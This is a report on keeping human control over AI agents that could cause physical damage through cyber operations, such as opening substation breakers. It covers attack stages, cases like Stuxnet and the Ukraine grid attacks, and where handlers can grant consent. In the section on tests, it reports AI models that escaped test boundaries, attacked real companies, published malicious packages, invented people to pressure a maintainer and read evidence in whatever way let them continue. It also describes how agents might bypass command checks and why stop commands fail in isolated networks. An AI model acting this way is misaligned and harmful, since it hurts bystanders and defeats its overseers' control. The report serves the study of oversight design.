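# Human control of AI that can cause physical damage through cyber operations, and who decides on escalation

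## The question and the terms it needs

Most cyber operations affect only computers and their data, as when an intruder copies files, deletes them or locks their owner out. A few are cyber operations with physical effects, which use code to make machinery do physical harm or stop working. The intruder usually does this through an industrial control system, meaning the computers and controllers that run equipment such as breakers, pumps and turbines. People used to do nearly all the work in such an operation, but AI agents can now do much of it. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that plans and takes a series of actions toward a goal with little or no step-by-step instruction. A government that sends one into a foreign power grid has to decide beforehand what the agent may do without approval and who can approve anything further.

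In an invented case, a state's AI agent has a foothold in an adversary's electricity network, meaning it controls at least one computer there. The agent needs six hours to get from that foothold to the control system of a substation. It can then open the circuit breakers, the switches that interrupt the current, 40 seconds after deciding to. Opening them cuts the power to a military base. The people who sent the agent do not know whether it will also cut the power to a hospital.

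This substation case raises two questions. One is whether the agent's handler must consent before the breakers open. The other is whose consent is enough: the handler's, a commander's, the president's or the legislature's.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the other. If the agent must wait for its handler to press a key before it opens the breakers, the handler may still be a junior officer with no authority to black out part of a foreign country. Or suppose the president approved the blackout a week ago, on condition that the adversary attacked first. This is pre-delegation, which means giving a subordinate or a machine authority in advance to act when stated conditions are met. The president has consented, but the breakers may still open with nobody watching.

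### Who could give consent

The handler is the person or small team that sets the agent's task, watches the agent and can stop it. Military documents call this role the operator.

In the United States, four other actors matter. Cyber Command is the part of the armed forces that conducts offensive cyber operations, and the handler in the substation case would probably work there. The Secretary of Defense heads the department that includes Cyber Command. The secretary is also called the Secretary of War because a 2025 executive order gave the department a second name, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on autonomous weapons. The president commands the armed forces. Congress writes the laws, controls funding and has the power to declare war, though how far that power covers cyberattacks is disputed.

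Three of these four are above the handler in a single chain of command. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a presidential order on AI in national security, defines the chain of command as the designated succession of individuals through whom authority, direction and control pass. Approval for an attack passes through this chain, and rules inside the executive branch determine how far up a request must go. Congress is outside the chain, so it can authorize an operation, forbid it, refuse to fund it or demand to be told about it, but it does not give orders to the handler.

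### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of human control nearly always use the image of a loop, meaning a cycle of decisions in which a person may or may not have a place. The army lawyer DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, follows the phrase back to a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, which sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. Human Rights Watch later drew a three-way distinction for weapons, and that version stuck. Carried over to an AI agent, it looks like this:

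| Position | Rule | The substation case |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | The agent cannot take a given action until a person approves it | The agent reaches the breakers, reports and waits |
| Human on the loop | The agent acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it | The handler has at most 40 seconds to intervene |
| Human out of the loop | Once launched, the agent acts without approval or live supervision | The handler learns of the blackout afterwards |

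DiNapoli's main complaint about the vocabulary is that a person's position depends on where one draws the loop, that is, on what counts as "a given action" in the first row. The example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front. The driver is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but only supervises, and so is on the loop, if the process is managing speed and distance. Military people disagree in the same way about what it means to give an initial order. DiNapoli cites Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former secretary general of NATO, who regards a human who only gives that order as out of the loop.

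The same argument could arise over the substation. A handler who typed "cut the power to the base" six hours earlier did make a decision, and an official could say in good faith that the operation had a human in the loop. Naming the action avoids this confusion. Here the action is opening the breakers, and a handler is in the loop only if the breakers stay shut until that handler approves opening them.

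The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines categories that match the loop terms only roughly. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention, and it counts as "operator-supervised" if the operator can step in and end the engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The Congressional Research Service treats semi-autonomous as equivalent to human in the loop, but the semi-autonomous category also includes "fire and forget" missiles, which nobody has to approve again after launch. The operator must have picked the target, and picking a general class of targets is not specific enough. By that test, the agent would be a semi-autonomous system if its handler told it at the outset to open particular breakers, and probably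 an autonomous one if the handler named the base and left the agent to work out which breakers feed it.

This can only be an analogy, because the directive explicitly excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, already mentions this exemption and adds that the phrase "human in the loop" appears nowhere in Pentagon policy. The best-known American rule on autonomous weapons therefore does not cover the agent in the substation case, and the most familiar term for controlling that agent has no official American definition. The directive's wording may also change, because in June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and to review it every year after that.

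The loop position is also not a fixed property of the machine. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. The drone can carry out a whole mission alone, and the company has marketed it with an "operator on the loop". But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final call on each target, which puts a human in the loop. An AI agent is at least as flexible. The same program could wait at the breakers, give the handler 40 seconds or go ahead unwatched, depending on how its owners configure it and the rules they set for its use.

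### Meaningful human control

A person in the loop does not necessarily control much. Suppose the agent asks its handler for permission to open the breakers but does not mention that the line supplies the hospital. A handler who approves the request without knowing this is in the loop, but has not decided to cut the hospital's power.

DiNapoli makes the same objection, that the loop sets no minimum quality for the human's part. The alternative is meaningful human control, which DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to adopt for targeting. In plain terms, it means control by a person who has the information, time and power to change the outcome. The phrase first appeared in a 2013 report by Article 36, a British nongovernmental organization, according to the Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway*.

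Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, arrived at a more detailed version by comparing what advocates of the idea had said with how armed forces already used weapons. They found three components:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
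- Designers have built and tested the weapon, and trainers have prepared the operators, so that control over it is effective.

The list does not include time as a separate item, although it seems hard to make an informed, conscious decision without some. The third component, which is easy to overlook, places part of the control months before the operation, with people who never see the target.

An essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) takes a stricter view. It argues that following a checklist, or having a kill switch one will never touch, is not meaningful control over the use of force. It prefers the word "mindful", for a user who is present, conscious and undistracted. A handler on the loop who is also watching five other agents would not meet that standard, even with a stop button within reach.

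There is no agreement on where the threshold lies, and governments use different phrases for it. The Cove, a professional site for Australian soldiers, reports that 42 states backed "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025. It gives the British standard as "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's as "appropriate levels of judgment and care". UN experts negotiating over autonomous weapons use "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in their draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025).

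The American phrase, from Directive 3000.09, is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, this means broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it, and what is "appropriate" can differ between weapons and settings. If the directive covered cyber operations, a commander who had thought hard about whether to send the agent might satisfy it without anybody approving the opening of the breakers.

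### Why physical effects get separate treatment

"Kinetic" is the military term for physical effects, but writers use it in two ways. In *Cyberattacks and the Constitution*, the legal scholar Waxman says a cyberattack can itself have kinetic effects, when code does something violent outside the computer. In *Differentiating Kinetic and Cyber Weapons to Improve Integrated Combat*, Dykstra, Inglis and Walcott (2020) reserve the word for weapons such as bombs and missiles, which they contrast with cyber weapons. "Physical effects" avoids this confusion and also covers cases like the substation, where nothing has to explode or even break. American military doctrine, as quoted by Dykstra and colleagues, already counts any "manipulation that leads to denial effects in the physical domains" as a cyberspace attack, and an open breaker fits that description well.

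Part of the reason for separate treatment is legal. The UN Charter generally forbids states to use force against each other, and "use of force" is the term for the level of harm at which that ban applies. Reading files falls far below that level, and deleting them usually does too. Waxman thinks a cyberattack probably counts as a use of force only if it directly causes significant physical destruction, such as a plane crash, or does widespread harm, such as by temporarily disabling a major electrical grid. In the substation case, one base and one hospital lose power. That is much less harm than disabling a major grid but much more than wiping a server, so lawyers could argue the case either way.

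Cyber operations also differ in whether their effects can be undone. Dykstra and colleagues, who wrote from the National Security Agency, the Naval Academy and Cyber Command, note that kinetic weapons almost always do irreversible damage, while some cyber effects are completely reversible. When an attacker stops flooding a network with traffic, the network recovers, and the right key unlocks encrypted files. Operations on machinery are harder to reverse. Stuxnet, the malicious code that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, destroyed centrifuges. In the substation case, an engineer can close a breaker again, perhaps within minutes, but restoring power would not undo a patient's death during the outage.

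Physical effects also raise the fear of escalation, which means a move to a more violent, wider or more dangerous level of conflict, whether or not anyone intends it. Waxman describes this fear as one of the main reasons many people want a legislature to approve military action in advance, since an act likely to provoke armed retaliation commits the whole country. Dykstra and colleagues argue that the purpose of a bomb is nearly always clear to the side it hits, whereas a cyberattack can leave both its purpose and its author in doubt. An officer on the side hit by the substation attack sees a base and a hospital lose power together, and has to guess whether this is a limited strike, a mistake or the start of a war. Such a guess could lead to retaliation, but Waxman finds little sign so far that cyberattacks provoke conventional military responses.

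### One foothold, several purposes

These distinctions are harder to apply because spying and attacking look alike from the outside for most of an operation. Waxman excludes gathering information and mapping a foreign network in preparation for a later attack from the definition of a cyberattack. But both require access to the network, as an attack does, and the same access can be used for all three.

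A missile gains access to its target and destroys it at almost the same moment. Dykstra and colleagues point out that with cyber weapons, access and effect are separate actions, and attackers sometimes establish access weeks or months before they use it. In the substation case, both happen in one afternoon. The agent spends six hours looking around, collecting passwords and moving from one computer to the next, as a spy would, and goes beyond spying only in the last 40 seconds.

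Permission to enter a network is therefore separate from permission to switch something off inside it, even when the same agent uses both. An official who approved an intelligence mission has not necessarily approved a blackout later that day.

The adversary has a harder problem, because a defender who finds the agent in the fifth hour can see that an intruder is close to the breakers but not whether its orders are to watch them or to open them. Waxman notes that states often see such intrusions as threatening whatever the intruder intended. Even an operation meant only to gather information therefore carries some risk of escalation. An AI agent with a broadly worded goal also creates uncertainty for its own side, because the program already in place may decide to switch from spying to attacking without new orders, software or people.

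## How an AI agent could turn code into physical damage

In the substation case, the agent takes six hours to reach the control system and 40 seconds to open the breakers. People who attacked real machinery in the past needed months to reach that stage, and some then made mistakes in the final step. AI agents can now do much of the early work in hours. There is far less evidence about how well they do the final step, which requires knowing how a particular plant behaves.

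### The stages of an attack

An intruder usually first enters the victim's office network through a deceptive email, a stolen password or an unfixed software flaw. The intruder then moves through that network looking for a machine that can communicate with the industrial control system, which a careful company keeps separate from its office systems.

Once the intruder has crossed that separation, they have to understand the physical process: what each controller runs, what its normal readings look like, and which safety devices will activate if something goes wrong. The intruder then sends the commands that cause the effect.

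How much an attacker must understand depends on the intended effect. Opening a breaker requires little knowledge because breakers are designed to open. Wrecking a generator requires much more, since the attacker must know what the machine cannot withstand and how to keep its protection systems from shutting it down first. Predicting the consequences can also be harder than causing them. In the substation case, the agent might find the right breakers on a network diagram, but the diagram may not show that the hospital shares the line or whether its backup generator works.

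Most of this used to be slow because skilled people had to do it. A complete offensive operation can take an expert weeks or months, according to *Introducing SOLVE+*, which describes a scoring scheme from Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the delay to human limits on how fast analysts can study targets, how fast operators can write code that exploits a flaw, how many campaigns one team can run at once, and how quickly it can rebuild its tools after using them. The paper also cites the scholar Lennart Maschmeyer, who argues that speed, intensity and control work against one another, so an attacker who hurries or wants a bigger effect tends to lose control of the result.

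Bahrami and colleagues believe AI can remove these limits. One of the five builds offensive AI agents for a living, so the group is not neutral. Their explanation fits the entry and movement stages well, but it fits the later stages less well because hiring more hackers does not help much when attackers lack a setting that only the plant's own engineers know.

### Attacks on real machinery

Stuxnet, the standard example of code that destroyed equipment, did so without anyone directing it. It targeted Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant, where thousands of centrifuges spin at very high speed. The computers that ran them had no internet connection, so the code had to travel on USB drives and across local networks, where its makers could not control it. Researchers and journalists generally attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially acknowledged it.

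No operator could direct Stuxnet to the right machines, so its makers wrote a description of them into the code. The security company Symantec analyzed the program in 2010 and 2011 and found that one attack routine ran only on a particular type of Siemens controller connected to at least 33 frequency converters, the devices that set a motor's speed. The converters had to come from one of two manufacturers, one Finnish and one Iranian, and had to be running between 807 and 1,210 hertz. On computers without that equipment, the code copied itself and did little else. When it found a match, it waited, then drove the motors far above their normal speed and later almost to a standstill, while hiding its changes from any engineer who inspected the controller's program.

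Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges around the beginning of 2010, and the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, judged Stuxnet a likely reason. That result required very specific knowledge. The New York Times reported in 2011 that Israel had tested the code on centrifuges of the same type.

The makers also tried to limit the code's spread. An infected USB drive would pass it to only three computers, and it would stop spreading after 24 June 2012. Neither limit kept it inside Natanz. By late September 2010, almost two years before the stop date, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60 percent of them in Iran. The hardware check is the reason there are no confirmed reports of physical damage elsewhere.

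In the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, by contrast, people did almost everything by hand. At least six months beforehand, the intruders emailed documents containing malware to staff at electricity distributors. They then collected passwords and learned how each company's control software worked. On 23 December they took over the dispatchers' computers and opened the breakers one after another, while some dispatchers watched their own cursors move. About 225,000 customers of three companies lost power. The attackers also wiped computers and disabled the devices that let dispatchers operate substations remotely. Crews restored power within about six hours by driving to substations and closing breakers manually.

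A year later, on 17 December 2016, attackers cut off a transmission substation near Kyiv, and the city lost roughly a fifth of its power for about an hour. They had put the breaker commands into a program, Industroyer, which could communicate using the protocols that substations use and was set to activate at a chosen time. This removed the need for a person in the loop to open each breaker, as the attackers had done in 2015. The second attack affected fewer people, but the attackers may have intended much worse. Dragos, an industrial security company, concluded in 2019 that they had also tried to disable protective relays, the devices that disconnect equipment before a fault can damage it. Engineers would then have restored power to an unprotected substation and perhaps wrecked it. The attempt to disable the relays failed because of mistakes in the code.

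Attackers used malicious code called Triton to target the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant. Such a system shuts a process down when pressure or temperature becomes dangerous, so an attacker who can rewrite it can remove the protection before causing an explosion or a gas release. The security company FireEye found that the intruders had been in the network for almost a year before they reached the workstation that programs the safety controllers. Although they had time, money and a real plant to study, they made an error that caused the controllers to shut the plant down in August 2017. Nobody was hurt, and the investigation that followed exposed the intruders.

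NotPetya, released on 27 June 2017, required none of this knowledge, yet the White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion. According to the American and British governments, Russian military hackers hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. From there it spread by itself and wiped every computer it could reach. It contained no commands for machinery, but it halted cargo terminals run by the shipping company Maersk and production at the drug maker Merck because the machinery depended on ordinary computers. Stuxnet and NotPetya both spread far beyond their targets, but only Stuxnet checked which system it was on before doing harm.

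Cyberattacks have had modest results in wartime. Bahrami and colleagues note that Russia's cyberattacks at the start of the 2022 invasion did limited damage to Ukrainian communications and energy, and that Ukraine recovered quickly. They think Stuxnet's task was easier than a battlefield weapon's because it did not matter which centrifuges broke or on which day. Attempts have continued, including one in spring 2025, when pro-Russian hackers tried and failed to disable a thermal power plant in western Sweden. The country's civil defence minister disclosed the attack a year later, according to the SANS Institute, a security training organisation.

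The Caracas blackout is much less well documented. On 3 January 2026 American forces entered the city to seize Nicolás Maduro, and parts of it lost power as they came in. Bahrami and colleagues treat the outage as a brief, well-timed cyber effect that supported a raid carried out mainly by special operations teams. President Trump said afterwards that American expertise had turned off most of the lights, and General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, named Cyber Command among the organisations that had helped clear the way. Neither explained which equipment the Americans had accessed, or how.

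American aircraft were also bombing targets in the area that night, which could also have cut power. A cyber operation seems likely to have caused at least part of the blackout, but how much is unclear. Bahrami and colleagues discuss the cyber operation as a traditional one and don't mention an AI agent.

### What AI agents have managed so far

The most useful public measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI builds simulated networks called ranges, gives an agent a goal inside one and lets it work alone. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes two of them. The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and Cooling Tower simulates a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. The table combines results from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability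 advancing?*, an earlier AISI post, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which covers a range with stronger security.

| Published | Model | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | Cooling Tower | Not solved |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 attempts |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 attempts |
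| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | Not solved |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run |

The two older ranges are easier than real life. The agent starts with a foothold, so they don't test whether it can break in, and AISI acknowledges that they have no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. As late as July, *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) stated that Mythos Preview struggled to get into a hardened network with active defenders.

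Part of that objection doesn't apply to Zero Energy, which AISI built with stronger security controls and no planted attack path, so the models had to find their own. Antipov (2026) reports in *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI*, published on a Russian security news site, that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and that its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. By that measure, six hours is a reasonable guess for the agent in the substation case.

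AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so a member of the public using the same models would not get the same results. Those safeguards would not constrain a state that builds its own model or has an arrangement with the developer, or anyone using an open-weight model, which people can download and run themselves. AISI found that open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by 6 to 10 months in its 2025 tests and that the gap had since narrowed. It did not predict whether they would match the jumps of spring 2026.

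AISI also measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human expert hours, that it completes with a given reliability. At 80 percent reliability, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon on a set of hacking exercises was 16 minutes. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the best models' horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend by a wide margin. Mythos Preview solved all six of the tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, every time, so the set is now too easy to measure its limit. But the exercises are self-contained puzzles, such as finding a flaw in one program, and they leave out the waiting and guesswork of a real intrusion.

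Cooling Tower is the more direct measure for industrial systems. The earlier version of Mythos Preview failed it, but AISI noted that the model got stuck on the ordinary IT sections, so the failure was little evidence of its skill with industrial equipment. The later version succeeded in three of ten attempts, and newer models would probably do better. But the designers of a range choose the simulated equipment and make sure that a solution exists, which isn't guaranteed at a real plant.

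Attackers have also used AI outside the laboratory. In 2025 China-linked groups used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, against foreign governments and critical infrastructure, in what Csernatoni and Pawlak call the first publicly reported large-scale operation of its kind. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decisions. Anthropic did not report that the model had operated any machinery. *AI can now power every stage of a cyberattack* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that by July 2026 researchers had found AI in use at every stage of an intrusion, from spotting flaws to issuing commands. Irregular mentions a swarm of agents that carried out an entire intrusion over several days.

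### Whether agents stay within their assigned targets

An agent that can break into networks on its own must also stay out of networks it is not supposed to target. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had failed to do this during tests.

OpenAI reported on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each incident, a Claude model had to find a hidden piece of data in a fictional company's network. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a setup error had given it access. They also did not say where it could look.

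Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to share a name with the fictional one. In at least one of four runs, it took passwords and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed within about an hour. One belonged to a security company that the model had not set out to attack, and the model then used that company's credentials to get further in. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one, then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

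In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. Each run in the four incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours, and nobody intervened. Anthropic tried to contact the companies from the first three incidents, and the two it reached had not noticed anything.

Anthropic first described all this as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had apparently mistaken the real internet for part of the exercise. It had changed its mind by September, after its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points partway through its record, with the evidence edited to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm but usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames recklessness and biased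 reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. Opus 4.7, by contrast, went ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it.

Newer models do better, but not well enough to rely on. In a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted targets, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the models acted only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

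AISI also had an incident, after deliberately leaving internet access open. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, and its *Incident Report* describes 19 actions against real people and organisations across 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. This activity began on 25 July. AISI's security staff noticed it on 28 July through general monitoring of network traffic, not through monitoring of the agents. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases.

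Anthropic's October account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), describes less serious behaviour. According to Anthropic, Claude models had run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data they were not supposed to have and worked around limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. In one case, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to recall someone who matched a description. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but IANS reports that the episodes prompted a White House directive telling AI firms to secure their systems.

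These episodes are hard to combine into a single failure rate. Anthropic's first search found six bad runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the same count for Mythos 5. Much of the difference probably comes from the conditions. AISI's agents had open internet access and a hard task, and in some runs a faulty prompt implied that no permitted solution existed.

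An agent inside a foreign power network would work in conditions more like AISI's. It would have a difficult goal and live connections to other organisations, and it could easily find its intended route blocked. Its handlers could tell it clearly which systems were off limits, which neither Anthropic nor AISI had done, but the agent would still have to recognise which system it was in. Opus 4.7 got that wrong over a company name, and substations can have similar names too. Stuxnet's makers ruled out such a mistake, because the code could not reason its way past the hardware check.

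### What AI has shortened, and what still depends on the plant

AI agents save attackers the most time in getting into a network and moving through it. In Anthropic's incidents, agents got into real organisations with basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords, and on Zero Energy two models found their own way through a better-defended network, possibly within hours. Reaching the industrial control system is probably getting faster too, because much of the work is similar, although three successes in ten on a simulated plant is thin evidence.

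Understanding the process is harder to speed up. An agent can read manuals, diagrams and configuration files much faster than a person can, which may save weeks if the plant keeps good records on its network. But records go out of date, and they miss some things that matter, such as a valve that sticks or a relay that someone reset last month. An agent might also have avoided the coding errors that spoiled Triton and part of the 2016 attack, but it would still have needed a copy of the equipment to practise on, like the one Stuxnet's makers reportedly built. Mistakes are also more serious at this stage. An intruder who guesses a password wrong on an office network can usually try again, while a wrong command to a safety controller can stop the plant and expose the intruder, or injure somebody.

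The need for plant knowledge therefore protects equipment from destruction better than it prevents blackouts. In 2015, attackers in Ukraine cut the power using the dispatchers' own controls, and an agent with access to those controls could do the same. In the substation case, the agent could probably open the breakers without knowing much about the network behind them, including whether they supplied the hospital.

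## Where a handler can hold control during an operation

The agent's owners can make it pause at several points between the order to attack the substation and the blackout. At each pause, the handler can review and refuse something different.

| Consent point | What the handler sees | What the handler can refuse | What is lost if the agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of target | A name, a location and intelligence about what the site supplies | The whole target or part of it | A person's judgement that the site is worth attacking and the likely harm acceptable |
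| Entry | The way in and, if known, whose machine it is | A route through a neutral country or a private company | The decision to break into a foreign network at all |
| Each move to a new machine | An address and the agent's guess at the machine's owner and purpose | A move onto a bystander's machine | Knowledge of the path, and the chance to keep the agent off it |
| Loading of the destructive step | The exact commands and the equipment they will reach | Any command, before it has changed anything | The last unhurried check, and a clear line between spying and attacking |
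| Execution | The state of the breakers and the news outside | The blackout itself, or its timing | The chance to call it off for reasons the agent cannot see |
| Continuation after the first effect | Reports of what actually lost power | A second breaker, or a repeat | The chance to stop while the harm is small |

A government is unlikely to let an agent choose the target deliberately, but it can do so by accident if it words an order loosely. If the handler names only the base, the agent chooses which breakers to open, and that choice determines who else loses power. An order to open two numbered breakers keeps the choice with people, provided somebody has studied the grid first.

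At entry, a handler's most useful check is who owns the machine the agent is about to break into. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the wrong company, and a person who saw the address beforehand might have stopped it.

Getting a handler's consent for each action is hardest while the agent is moving through the network, because it may try hundreds of machines in six hours and no handler can usefully review requests at that rate. The handler could instead approve a boundary, such as the power company's own range of addresses, and have the agent ask only before crossing it. The China-linked attackers whose 2025 campaign Anthropic disclosed did something similar. According to Anthropic, they let the model do most of the work but decided for themselves when to go from scouting to breaking in, when to use stolen passwords on further systems, and what data to take. An address boundary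 can still include machines the power company doesn't own, such as a contractor's laptop.

Loading means putting the harmful commands in place without sending them. Industroyer's makers did this by writing the breaker commands into the program in advance. An AI agent might skip this stage by composing each command as it goes, so its designers would have to build in a pause. They could make the agent write its commands into a script that runs unaltered after the handler approves it. A power engineer could then read the script before it runs and ask what else the two breakers feed. This is probably the most valuable pause in the substation case, because the plan is specific by then and the power is still on.

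Deciding when to run the script is separate from approving it. A ceasefire might begin in the fifth hour, or the base might take in civilians fleeing a flood. The handler could hear about either event, but the agent would know only what it could find on the network.

After the blackout starts, engineers may close the breakers again within minutes. An agent trying to keep the base dark would then have a reason to reopen them or lock the engineers out, and each repeat would lengthen the hospital's outage. The attackers in Ukraine in 2015 worked by hand, so a person decided each time whether to go on. An agent needs an explicit rule to stop and ask its handler before it acts again.

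Each request for consent also increases the risk of discovery. The agent has to send a message out of the network and wait for an answer, and defenders look for that kind of traffic. A commander who wants the operation to stay hidden therefore has a reason to make the agent ask less often.

The handler also depends on the agent's account of what it has found, and that account may be wrong. A request that includes the controller's configuration file is safer than one with only a summary, but people tend to accept a machine's recommendation even when they have the evidence to question it.

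### Limits that work without a live handler

The agent's owners can also set limits before launch that apply whether or not anyone is watching. If a limit is part of the agent's written instructions, it works only if the model interprets it correctly and follows it. Owners can instead enforce the limit with ordinary code that checks every command before passing it on, which does not rely on the model's interpretation. But an agent that can write and run programs on a captured machine may be able to bypass the checking code, because those programs can send commands directly.

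**Target lists** name the machines the agent may attack, or those it must leave alone. A list of permitted machines is safer, since nobody can list every hospital, school and water company an agent might come across. Lists also go out of date, for example when an administrator gives a listed address to a different machine. Just Security describes a similar problem with drones, in which a brigade sends a swarm against a particular formation of tanks, but the formation scatters before the swarm arrives. It is uncertain whether the swarm may then hunt for the tanks one by one.

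**Checks on the machine** address this by testing the equipment, as Stuxnet did before it acted. The code might look for a particular controller model, serial number or arrangement of breakers, and stop if there is no match. Such a check can confirm that the agent has found the right breaker, but not whether the same line supplies a hospital. A defender can also build a decoy that passes the check. The US Army has explored how to lure and manipulate hostile AI agents, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026), and other armed forces have good reason to do the same.

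**Limits on copying** cap how far a self-copying program can spread. Capping only the number of copies that each copy can make does little to contain it. If every copy makes three more, the tenth round alone produces 59,049 (3^10). Stuxnet's limit on copies per USB drive did not contain it. If the program must also stop after three rounds, it makes 39 copies in total (3 + 9 + 27). Combining a cap on rounds with a list of permitted machines is safer, because one of those 39 copies could still reach a hospital.

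**Expiry dates** make the program shut down or delete itself after a set time. For the substation, that could be hours, far less than Stuxnet's makers allowed. The program usually has to rely on its host machine's clock, which can be wrong on isolated industrial computers, but its designers can have it count its own running time instead. Expiry doesn't reverse what the program has already done, so a breaker it has opened stays open.

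**Stop commands** are the only one of these limits that lets people act on something they learn after launch. The command has to reach every copy of the agent. Each copy also has to verify that the command came from the handler, or a defender who captured one copy could shut down the rest. If the agent stops after disabling a substation's protective relays, the equipment stays unprotected until somebody notices. A safe stop may therefore require the agent to undo its last few steps, which takes time and a working connection to the equipment.

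### Why a stop command fails in an isolated network

An air-gapped network has no connection to the internet or any other network. Code usually enters on a USB drive or an engineer's laptop, as Stuxnet did at Natanz, and the handler then cannot message it remotely. A second USB drive could in principle carry in a stop command, but somebody would have to plug it into the right network, possibly days later.

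WannaCry, malicious code that spread around the world in May 2017, showed how much a stop signal depends on a connection. Before doing any damage, the code tried to contact a particular web address, and it shut down if it got an answer. After a security researcher registered the address, new infections quickly became far less harmful. But WannaCry kept running on networks where it couldn't reach the address.

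Designers can make the agent stop unless it keeps receiving permission to continue. This works well on a connected network, because losing the connection halts the attack. On an air-gapped network, the agent would stop as soon as it arrived because it could not receive permission.

A handler's control also depends on where the AI model runs. If it runs on the handler's own computers and sends commands over the internet, cutting the connection stops it from making new decisions. An air-gapped network has no such connection, so either the model has to run inside the network or the agent has to leave a fixed program there to finish the job. The strongest models need far more computing power than a control-room PC has, so a model running inside the network would probably be weaker. The handler would have the least control over the agent there, and its judgement would also be poorest.

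For an air-gapped target, the handler's last real chance to refuse comes before the code crosses the gap. Approving the crossing also approves everything the code does afterward, including moving through the network, opening the breakers and any repeat. Target lists, machine checks, copying limits and expiry dates still work inside the network, but they reflect only what people knew when they wrote them.

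### The Army's ECHOTRIBBLE programme

The US Army has asked companies for an agent that could operate in these conditions. The programme, ECHOTRIBBLE, belongs to Army Cyber Command, which leads offensive and defensive cyber operations for the Army. The command's technology centre runs it with the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center (CFIC), a defence nonprofit. Much of the programme is public. Pearl (2026) notes in *Documents Reveal Military Plan for Agentic AI That Hacks U.S. Adversaries* that CFIC's website lists it as the "Agentic C2 Framework Tool", where C2 stands for command and control.

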